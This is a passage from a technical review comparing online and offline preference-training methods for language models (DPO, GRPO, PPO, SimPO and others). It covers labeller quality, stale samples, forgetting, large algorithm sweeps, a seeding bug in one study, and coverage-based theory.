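The online runs used fresh answers and a labeller much stronger than the policy. Guo's group also repeated the TL;DR run with smaller PaLM 2 models choosing the better answer, which shows how much the labeller contributed. The table gives online DPO's win rates as judged by Gemini Pro. RLAIF is RLHF with a reward model trained on labels from a language model.

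| Labeller | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With either of the smaller labellers, online DPO lost to offline DPO trained on human labels, so fresh answers did not make up for worse labels on this task. On helpfulness, a larger policy trained by online DPO with PaLM 2-XS as the labeller did beat offline DPO, by 59.4%. How good the labeller must be for online DPO to beat offline DPO therefore varies with the task and the policy.

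Guo's group came closest to comparing losses alone when they trained online DPO with the same reward model as RLAIF. DPO did better, which agrees with Lanchantin's AlpacaEval results. But this version of DPO won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO labelled directly by PaLM 2-L. The group suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the policy's answers moved away from those the reward model was trained on.

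*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that online AI feedback wastes information when the labeller picks a winner instead of giving a score, and that DPO-type losses were not designed for online use. Lanchantin's results weaken the second claim, because online DPO performed about as well as GRPO even though GRPO used scores.

A developer who can't relabel continuously may still gain from a single refresh. *BPO* (2024) reports the effect of one extra round of data collection on the win rate against human-written references. On TL;DR the rate rose by 8.2 points to 80.2%, and on helpfulness it rose by 6.9 points to 89.1%. Part of the gain may come from the BPO method, which also keeps the policy close to the model that generated the data.

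### Stale samples with GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only with fresh answers, so their experiment doesn't show how a longer interval affects it. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) partly filled this gap in *GAC* by training Qwen3-1.7B on maths with GRPO, using samples delayed by a fixed number of updates. Training was stable with fresh samples, but it collapsed at around update 220 with a lag of 8, update 150 with a lag of 16 and update 130 with a lag of 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

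A lag of 32 is the average age of answers at a refresh interval of 65. Lanchantin's DPO run at $s=100$ used older answers on average and tied for the best result on maths. The models and settings differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that online DPO is harmed less by stale answers than PPO is.

One reason may be the probability ratio that PPO and GRPO use to correct for old samples. If each token in a 500-token answer has become 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 145. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how large ratios make updates noisy, while clipping them introduces bias. GRPO usually applies the ratio token by token, which keeps it smaller but does not remove the problem. DPO's loss has no such ratio, because it does not require the pair of answers to come from a particular model.

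*GAC* suggests a different cause. With fresh samples, successive gradients were almost perpendicular, but with stale ones they increasingly pointed the same way, and this began before the reward fell. A hundred steps of equal length move a policy a hundred step lengths from its start if they are aligned, but only ten if they are perpendicular to one another. The paper proposes shrinking the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and skipping the update if the two are too similar. It reports that this matches synchronous training even at high staleness.

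Slightly old samples may need little correction. *DORA* (2026) examined about 365,000 answers from runs in which samples could be at most three updates old. Fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%, but the gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for problem difficulty. This shows that slightly old answers are no less accurate on equally hard problems, but not that they train the policy equally well. Old answers come more often from hard problems, which need longer answers that are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. Discarding the oldest samples can therefore tilt training towards short, easy problems, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns.

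### What happens to earlier abilities

Online and offline methods may also differ in how much they make a model forget outside the task it is trained on. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, GRPO left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

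The difference could come from GRPO's use of the model's own answers or from its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld's group tested all four combinations of these two factors on the science questions.

| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, offline | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |
| Own answers, online | Reinforcement on correct answers only | GRPO |

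SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model. When it was used to train a model to prefer GPT-4o's correct answers to another model's incorrect ones, the trained model forgot about as much as it did with supervised fine-tuning. Training only on the policy's own correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers rather than on the negative examples, which contradicts an explanation that Lai and colleagues proposed the same year.

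The group found that forgetting increases with how far the model moves from its starting point on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The training method affected forgetting only by changing how far the model moved. When the researchers built training labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible movement, supervised fine-tuning on them caused less forgetting than RL.

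A small example shows why training on a model's own answers keeps it close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model solves a problem by method A in 40% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other half. Keeping only the correct answers gives 80% A and 20% B, at a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Training on example answers that always use method B would make the model equally accurate, but at a divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.30. The group prove that, of all fully correct models, the one that keeps the correct answers in their existing proportions is always closest to the starting model. Their proof that policy-gradient training reaches this solution relies on assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. It also averages the divergence over the trained model's answers, whereas their forgetting law averages it over the starting model's.

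These results apply to offline DPO only by analogy. DPO, unlike SimPO, has a reference model that may limit the drift. The offline runs also trained on other models' answers, so they combined the initial shift with the gradual one. Offline DPO on the model's own answers, as in Lanchantin's experiment, might forget less than SimPO did. Shenfeld and colleagues say they did not study online methods with off-policy samples, which leaves the settings between fully offline and fully on-policy training untested.

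Another of Lanchantin's experiments shows that online training alone does not prevent forgetting. The group trained models with online DPO on maths, chat or both, then tested each one on maths and chat.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
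| Both in the same batches | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 12.4 points, and chat training after maths training lowered the score by more than the maths training had raised it. Mixing the two kinds of prompt avoided nearly all of this loss. The losses could still fit Shenfeld's law if the chat runs moved the model a long way, since a learned reward model can keep rewarding longer or more elaborate answers after a correctness check would have stopped. The experiment has no offline version, so offline DPO might have lowered the score even more.

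## Large sweeps across algorithms, rewards and model sizes

Most controlled comparisons cover two or three methods, but developers have many more to choose from. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), an open-source training library, implements more than 75 post-training methods, and comparing every pair separately would take at least 2,775 studies. A sweep compares many methods using the same code, data and tests, but researchers can put less effort into tuning each one.

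### Eighteen algorithms on a small model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 TPU-hours. It covers seventeen algorithms according to its abstract, but its results table lists eighteen. The workshop version, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, covered sixteen. Every run started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already fine-tuned for the task.

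The group trained on TL;DR twice, once with a learned reward model of the same size and once with a fixed rule that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. On HH-RLHF they used only a learned reward model. They picked each algorithm's best runs by reward and ROUGE, then compared them with the SFT model on 200 prompts. They report no win rates for the rule-based reward, so the results don't show whether the ranking holds across reward types.

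These are some of the win rates against the SFT model, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge. Best-of-N cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several sampled answers.

| Method | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
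| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |
| Deep Q-network | 35% | 42% |

DPO in this table is online because the group's implementation collects new preferences during training, so the sweep does not compare offline DPO with online RL. Its results are consistent with Lanchantin's finding that DPO and GRPO perform about equally well when both learn from newly generated answers.

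With 200 prompts, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two methods is about nine points. GRPO's six-point lead over DPO on TL;DR is within that margin, while DPO's leads of 11 and 10 points over PPO are just outside it. All eighteen methods ranked similarly on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. IPO was the main exception. It did no better than the SFT model on HH-RLHF, although the abstract calls it consistently strong.

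The judge adds further uncertainty, because Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its errors were random, even a policy that always gave the better answer would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO's 75% could exceed that by chance, but DPO's 69% would imply that DPO gave the better answer on nearly every prompt. More likely, the judge is more accurate on these pairs or its errors favour the trained policies.

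### What the search over settings covered

Each algorithm had the same search budget, with three values each for the learning rate, the KL weight and one algorithm-specific setting, such as GRPO's group size. That makes 27 combinations, or at most about 1,460 runs for eighteen algorithms on three tasks. The researchers do not explain the other 2,000 or so runs. Some of the best runs used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is not among the three values they say they tried, so the search must have differed from the one they describe.

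GRPO, DPO and both versions of REINFORCE did best at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ on all three tasks. This was the lowest rate in the search, so a lower one might have worked better. The group concludes that weak KL penalties tend to work best, but with the learned reward models, DPO did best at the strongest penalty tested.

The setting varied specifically for PPO was the sampling temperature. PPO did best on both TL;DR tasks at 2.0, the highest value tested. At that temperature, a token that is normally 100 times as likely as another is only ten times as likely to be sampled. The search did not vary batch size, advantage normalisation or $\lambda$, which had greatly affected PPO in experiments by Xu's group and by Ahmadian and colleagues. PPO may therefore have ranked in the middle because of settings that the search left fixed.

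The paper gives the best setting for each algorithm but not the scores for the other settings, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking depends on tuning. The group warns that bad settings can cause collapse, and shows a policy that answered a prompt by repeating the fragment "increa" over and over.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), five GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model raised the reward by 2.07 to 2.12 points, while five PPO runs raised it by 0.92 to 1.92. The PPO runs covered a wider range of settings, so this doesn't prove that GRPO is easier to tune. But two of the PPO runs differed only in the learning rate, and cutting it from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6}$ increased the gain from 0.92 to 1.91. A search in tenfold steps, like Spangher's, can easily miss such a difference.

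### Eight algorithms at four sizes

In a single-author preprint of March 2026, Li covered more model sizes but used one setting per method. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models in about 240 runs, using his or her own framework, oxRL. The preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems, and SFT used the dataset's reference solutions. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent, counting only answers in the required format. SGRPO is Li's name for ordinary GRPO with token-level probability ratios. GSPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO.

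| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points and SFT by 3.6. The 95% margin on 1,319 test questions is about four points, so the lead over DPO is well outside it and the lead over SFT is within it. SFT's lead over DPO reflects different training data as well as different losses. The listed settings give the offline methods only about 150 updates, so the results may favour methods that learn quickly at the start.

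Online training had no advantage at 0.5 billion parameters, where SGRPO scored slightly lower than DPO. Li's explanation is that the larger model produced enough correct answers to learn from. If the starting models' test scores approximate their success rates, a group of four answers contained both right and wrong ones 58% of the time at 0.5B and 77% at 1.5B. This difference is consistent with Li's explanation but seems too small to account for the whole effect. The oxRL documentation recommends partial credit for maths when pass-or-fail rewards are too sparse, and switching to pass-or-fail once accuracy exceeds about 20%. The 0.5B model started just below that threshold.

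Li also tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a harder set of problems. The gap between the best and worst of five methods shrank from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54, with SFT at 27.0%, SGRPO at 26.6% and DPO at 26.5%. With 5,000 problems, the margin of error for a difference is about 1.7 points, so the change in order could be chance. All these models had trained on GSM8K, and Li reports no MATH score for the starting model. The differences learned on GSM8K did not transfer to MATH, but the choice of method may still matter when a model trains on hard maths, where Xiong's group found GRPO 7.5 points ahead of iterative DPO.

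Scores on three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense also barely changed. The trained models averaged 59.0% to 59.5%, compared with 59.3% for the starting model, so neither SGRPO nor the offline methods caused noticeable forgetting in these short runs.

### Whether rankings change with model size

Li's main claim is that the ranking of methods reverses with scale. SimPO was the worst offline method up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, while SFT fell from first at 3 billion to last at 7 billion. Li ran no online RL at 3 or 7 billion, explaining that each run needed two GPUs. The reversal therefore applies only to offline methods, and the experiments don't test whether online RL keeps its lead on larger models.

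Much of the reversal also depends on how strictly answers are scored. Strict scoring requires a set format, while flexible scoring extracts the number from freer text. The 3B results in this table come from Li's original single runs.

| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
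| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3B, the starting model gave the right number far more often than it used the right format. SFT and DPO appear to improve the model under strict scoring, but every method appears to make it worse by at least 18 points under flexible scoring. At 7B, SimPO falls from first under strict scoring to fourth under flexible scoring, and DPO takes first. DPO still beats SFT by 4.7 points, so part of the reversal remains.

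SimPO's strict score is higher than its flexible score. Li attributes this to unusually good formatting, but it may mean that SimPO's answers were less tidy, because flexible scoring should accept any correct answer that strict scoring accepts unless the model writes other numbers afterwards. For the 1.5B models, strict and flexible scores differ by less than 1.5 points for all five offline methods, which suggests that formatting does not explain the gaps between the methods. Li reports no flexible score for SGRPO, so some of its lead over DPO could still come from formatting.

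The training method also changed with size. Models up to 3B had all their weights trained, while the 7B models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. According to Li, a two-by-two test rules out LoRA as the cause of the reversal, but one of the four cells is empty because no 7B model was fully trained. At 3B, LoRA made little difference to strict scores, but this is weak evidence about 7B because the 3B scores depend so heavily on format.

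A more carefully tuned study also found that model size matters, though without such a large reversal. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight offline methods on UltraFeedback. Four had pairwise losses, like DPO's, which depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. The other four had pointwise losses, which separately raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's.

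With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise and pointwise methods were hard to tell apart. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise methods scored 13.5% to 17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of such a clean split would be one in 70. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same pattern.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to shift scores even when the answers are already in the right order. This would matter little when the task is easy or too hard for the model. They don't extend the explanation to online training, but their results still suggest caution about a sweep like Spangher's, because a 2-billion-parameter model may not show differences that appear in larger ones.

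### The seeding bug and the 20 DPO variants

Li initially ran each offline method with several random seeds, and accuracy was almost always identical across seeds. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. The only exception was an IPO run at 0.5B, which scored about half a point lower than the two IPO runs with other seeds. The training data shuffler had its own seed, which defaulted to zero, and the framework never changed it. Nearly all the repeated runs were therefore duplicates, so their agreement did not show how much results vary.

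After fixing the bug, Li retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B parameters. DPO's average fell to 49.1%, and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. SGRPO's lead over DPO grew from 6.8 points to 8.9, so the correction accounts for part of the headline gap. The ranking of the methods did not change.

After the correction, the main table still reports zero variation for most offline methods at 0.5B and several at 7B, where the repeated runs were copies. At 3B, the seed 42 scores for both DPO and SimPO match those from before the correction to two decimal places, so they may come from the old runs. The other DPO run at that size scored four points lower.

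Li also trained 20 DPO variants at 1.5B parameters with five seeds each. ORPO, which combines preference learning with supervised fine-tuning, came first with 53.9%. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, and SimPO came last with 38.2%. Li divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the 19 comparisons to reduce false positives. At the resulting threshold of 0.26%, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

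This evidence is weaker than it sounds because scores typically varied by about two points between seeds. With five runs per method, a variant would need a true lead of roughly seven points to have an 80% chance of passing the test. Li puts the detectable difference at one point, which is far too low. The leads of 4.1 points for ORPO and 3.9 points for DPOP, which is designed to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling, could both be real.

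The reported results across seeds are also inconsistent. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 variants had exactly the same final loss with all five seeds because of the sampler's behaviour, but the results table shows accuracy varying between seeds for every variant. Some of the text may describe runs from before the fix.

ODPO's score of 48.4% is probably not a result for online DPO. Li lists the variant as "Online DPO", but in the oxRL documentation ODPO stands for offset DPO, which adds an offset to the preference margin, and online DPO is listed separately.

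### Li's ranking of factors

Li ranks the factors by their effect on GSM8K accuracy: about 50 points for model scale, 10 for the training paradigm, 9 for online versus offline training and 1 for the loss function. This ranking has the same weakness as Ivison's, because the size of each effect depends on which alternatives were tested. Several of the figures also have other problems.

The 50 points for scale match DPO's rise from 34.0% at 0.5B to 83.9% at 7B. But the evaluation used no worked examples at 0.5B and eight at 7B, and DPO's strict score was lower at 3B than at either 0.5B or 7B. The 9 points for online training are the gap between SGRPO and DPO at 1.5B. The gap would be about 4 points against ORPO, and SGRPO had no lead over DPO at 0.5B.

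The estimate that the choice of loss function changes scores by only about 1 point seems to predate the seeding fix. At 1.5B parameters, DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of one another before the fix and within 3.2 points after it. The spread across all 20 variants was 15.7 points. Li's results support using plain DPO as a default, but they don't support the 1-point estimate.

### Breadth and tuning effort

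A sweep can show whether one algorithm fairly represents its family. In Spangher's results, online DPO scores an average of 10.5 points higher than PPO but 2.5 lower than GRPO. In Li's, SGRPO beats offline DPO by 8.9 points, GSPO scores 9.5 points below it, and CISPO fails almost completely. A study that tested only one online method could have reported any of these gaps as the difference between DPO and online RL.

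Each method gets less tuning in a large sweep, and SimPO is an example. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin of 0.5. SimPO multiplies $\beta$ by the gap in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected answers, so that gap has to reach 5 to meet the target. The average token in the chosen answer must then be about 150 times as probable as the average token in the rejected one. With a target this high, the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart long after the model has learned to prefer the chosen one.

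Gorbatovski and colleagues instead tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method. On TL;DR with a 3-billion-parameter model, SimPO won 91.6% of comparisons and DPO won 91.2%. On Arena-Hard with an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO scored 19.0%. The tasks differ from Li's, but SimPO evidently isn't a poor method in general, and it can work well in smaller models.

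Tuning one hyperparameter can matter more than the choice among well-tuned methods. ASFT, a pointwise method, originally had no $\beta$, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski's group added the parameter and tuned it, which raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43.4 points to 87.2%. After tuning, the best and worst of the eight methods differed by only 5.4 points.

A small search probably hurts online RL most, because online RL has more settings that can go wrong. *SuperHF* (2023) reports that its team needed many months and hundreds of training runs to get acceptable results from PPO on a LLaMA model with an early version of TRL. Current software should need less work, but Spangher's sweep allowed only about 27 combinations of settings per algorithm and task, and Li's allowed only one. A low score for PPO or CISPO in these sweeps is therefore better evidence that the method needs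 more tuning than that it performs poorly when well tuned.

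## Explaining the gap: coverage and sampling

In most comparisons, offline DPO and the reward model for online RLHF learn from the same preference pairs, so it is puzzling that online training often does better. One group of explanations concerns coverage, meaning how well the answers in the data represent the answers a policy might give. Another concerns sampling, meaning whether the policy trains on its own current answers.

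### What the DPO loss leaves open

Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach from a set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss on those pairs, but that other policies minimise the DPO loss and PPO cannot reach them. The proof assumes that both methods are solved exactly. It relies on a counterexample with three possible answers, which also works with less extreme numbers than theirs.

Suppose the reference model gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data consist of one pair in which answer 1 beats answer 2. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is

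$$-\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(1)}{0.45} - \log\frac{\pi(2)}{0.45}\right) = \log\left(1 + \frac{\pi(2)}{\pi(1)}\right).$$

Answer 3 does not appear in it. The table compares two policies, assuming that the true rewards are 2, −2 and 0.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | DPO loss | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
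| A | 0.954 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 1.87 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.19 | 1.82 | −1.63 |

Policy A is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective that both methods share. Policy B is worse than the untrained reference model, yet its DPO loss matches A's except for a small rounding difference. This can happen because the loss does not constrain the probability of answers that are missing from the data.

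The example doesn't show that training would end at B. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a DPO update raises the score of answer 1, lowers that of answer 2 by the same amount and leaves that of answer 3 unchanged. In that case, training that starts from the reference model passes exactly through policy A and makes answer 3 steadily less likely.

In a neural network, though, answers share weights, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of answers outside it. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three answers that start out equally likely, with the features of answer 2 halfway between those of the other two. The answers could be short, medium and long. Training on a pair that ranks medium above short shifts the weights towards length, so the long answer gains most. Once the odds of medium against short have risen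 by a factor of 7.4, the probabilities are about 2% for short, 12% for medium and 87% for long.

Both answers in the pair have become less likely, as often happens in real DPO runs, and the long answer has become more likely even though it wasn't in the preference data. This is an improvement if people like long answers best, but if they like medium answers best, DPO has made the model's answers too long.

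Xu's group looked for such errors in small neural networks, using eight prompts with eight possible answers each. For one answer that the data did not cover, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

Their evidence from SafeRLHF is harder to interpret. When DPO started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on general instructions, 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe. This rose to 71.8% when the starting model was also fine-tuned on safe answers, which brought it closer to the preference pairs. But the extra fine-tuning also teaches safety directly. It appears to have raised the share of safe answers from 41.6% to 52.1% before DPO began, so the closer match between model and data may explain only part of the gain.

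### Testing five possible causes

In 2024, Tang and colleagues investigated which differences between online and offline training produce the gap. Their policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label preference pairs for four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. They trained the offline policies on these pairs. For the online runs, they trained a preference model the size of the policy on the same pairs, then used it to judge fresh answers.

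The online and offline runs both used the IPO loss. The gold model measured quality as the win rate against a fixed policy over 2,048 prompts. At equal KL divergence, online training did better than offline training on all four tasks, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. The SFT model had been fine-tuned on both answers in every pair, so the stored answers already resembled its own. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from data written by unfamiliar models.

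One possible cause was that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the group saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an online run and trained new policies on them offline. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online result. When the group shuffled them, most of the gap returned, even though the prompts, answers and labels were the same. Only on Chatbot Arena did the shuffled data nearly match online performance.

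Shuffled online data also did little better than the ordinary offline pairs. This comparison is harder to interpret because the gold model labelled the ordinary pairs, while the smaller preference model labelled the online ones. The online pairs' less accurate labels could have offset some of the benefit of their wider range of answers. The comparison with the online run does not have this problem.

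Shuffling the order a little did not hurt performance, but shuffling it thoroughly did. This fits the later finding that DPO can go many updates between refreshes.

They next considered whether the stored answers were too poor. The final policy from an online run had a very high win rate, so they sampled two answers to each prompt from it and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model, even with a tuned learning rate and 20,000 updates. According to the theory behind IPO, the trained policy should have been better than the one that generated the data, but it was far worse.

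Tang's group suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data cover every possible answer. Training can also lower the loss without noticeably changing what the policy writes. If the SFT model would write the better of two answers with probability $10^{-40}$, raising this to $10^{-38}$ while the other answer's probability stays the same widens the log-probability gap by 4.6, but the policy would still almost never write the better answer.

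Other datasets support this reading. When each pair combined an answer from partway through online training with one from the end, the two answers differed widely in quality, but this did not help either. Results were better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. Pairs of SFT answers and answers from partway through training did about as well as the original pairs, and which did better depended on the task. For offline training, then, how close the answers were to what the starting model would write mattered more than how good they were.

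Another experiment tested whether poor classification could explain the offline policies' weaker answers. A DPO or IPO policy can act as a classifier by picking the answer with the higher implicit reward as the winner. The offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better answers. Across checkpoints, classification accuracy had little positive correlation with win rate.

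Offline training therefore succeeded in lowering its loss, but the resulting policy did not write well. The probability of the chosen answers fell in every run, and fell furthest in the offline ones. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers in each pair. Online training constantly changes the pairs, so the policy never becomes good at classifying any fixed set, but each update uses answers it currently writes.

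Even the online policies ranked their own samples no better than chance. An exactly optimal policy would rank them almost perfectly, so all of these policies were probably far from the solution the theory describes.

To test whether the contrastive loss caused the gap, Tang's group replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the better of two answers. The gap remained except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training matched or slightly exceeded online training. With this loss, offline training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so the order of the data, which had mattered with IPO, made little difference.

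Finally, they trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters while keeping the same small preference model. On two of the three tasks, the larger policies learned nearly as much from shuffled online data as from online training. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank much more slowly as the policies grew. A wider range of answers may therefore account for more of the difference in large models than in small ones. But the larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer updates, and the small preference model may have limited the online runs.

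These experiments are among the most careful on the question, but they tested models that are small by 2026 standards, used only training prompts and did not include PPO. Tang's group still expected some of the findings to carry over.

### When on-policy sampling helps most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked when fresh samples are worth generating. They expected this to depend on whether the starting model already writes high-reward answers fairly often.

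The first test used sequences of ten tokens with a known reward. The policy imitated the best of several samples, and every run used the same total number of samples. Sampling small batches often, from the latest policy, worked better than sampling large batches rarely. The difference was much smaller when the best sequences were already common under the starting policy.

The same pattern appeared in language models trained with PPO on artificial preferences about length. The reward model learned these preferences from pairs, as in ordinary RLHF.

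| Task | Preferred answers | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | Similar to the starting model's answers | Faster progress |
| Mode Length | Close to the average of 203 tokens | Similar to the starting model's answers | Little difference |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | 95% artificially shortened | Faster progress, with wider gaps |

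Fresh samples helped here without any new labels, probably because they reflect the answers the policy is currently likely to write, so each update can move probability a little further towards the rare answers that score well. If good answers are already common, the policy needs to change little. Fresh samples also helped two simpler methods on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic preference dataset, with Pythia 1.4B as the policy.

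Reusing a batch for several updates is different from letting it go stale. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, and Tajwar's group attribute this to its correction for old data. Imitating the best samples worked better with two updates per sample but worse with many more, because repeated imitation pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them.

Tajwar's group also studied the negative gradient, their term for a loss actively lowering the probability of some answers. PPO has a negative gradient and trains on fresh samples. Offline DPO has only the negative gradient, RAFT has only the fresh samples, and fine-tuning on stored chosen answers has neither. On the short token sequences, offline methods with a negative gradient found better policies than offline imitation. The group reports that negative gradients and fresh samples have complementary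 benefits.

One explanation is that imitation pushes up the probability of all good answers at once, while methods that use fresh samples or some forms of negative gradient quickly concentrate on a subset of them, called mode-seeking behaviour. This can help when the aim is a single good answer, but a developer who needs varied outputs may not want it.

These findings could explain Tang's exception. If the SFT model already generated many of the answers that the gold model scored highly on Chatbot Arena, the order of the data would matter little there, and fine-tuning on the winning answers could be enough. Tang and colleagues did not measure this, so this explanation is a guess.

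### Global and local coverage

Song's group turned the idea behind the three-answer example into a mathematical comparison. They assume that the reference model wrote the pairs and define global coverage as the smallest constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for which

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

holds for every policy, prompt and answer. The constant is the largest factor by which any policy could raise an answer's probability above the reference model's. In the example it is 10, because a policy could always choose answer 3, whose reference probability is 0.10. If the reference model wrote the pairs, 18% of them would compare answer 3 with another answer, and policy B would soon incur a high loss.

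Natural language has far more possible answers than any dataset can hold. For a 100-token answer in which each token has a reference probability of one half, the factor is already about $10^{30}$.

Local coverage requires the same kind of bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that this is enough for online RLHF but not for DPO. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers, where the learned reward is the reward model for online RLHF and the implicit reward for DPO. DPO then falls short of the best possible policy by at most about $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and online RLHF by at most about $C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and can be much smaller.

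The difference arises because online RLHF restrains the policy on answers it newly generates, while DPO restrains it only on answers in a fixed dataset. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, a policy trained with online RLHF has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most $2R/\beta$, but there is no such limit for a policy trained with DPO.

Song's group say their proof avoids a weakness in Xu's counterexample, which allows DPO's reward errors to be arbitrarily large and treats preferences as certain. In Song's proof, the implicit reward is nearly correct on everything the reference model writes. Suppose the reference model never writes answer 3, $\beta = 1$, and the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on answers 1 and 2. The probabilities of answers 1 and 2 then total about 99%, and answer 3 gets the remaining 1%. The KL divergence is infinite, so the shared objective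 falls to minus infinity.

That conclusion is less extreme in practice, because language models don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model gave answer 3 a probability of $10^{-50}$, the same 1% would add only about 1.1 to the divergence. The actual harm would depend on how bad answer 3 is.

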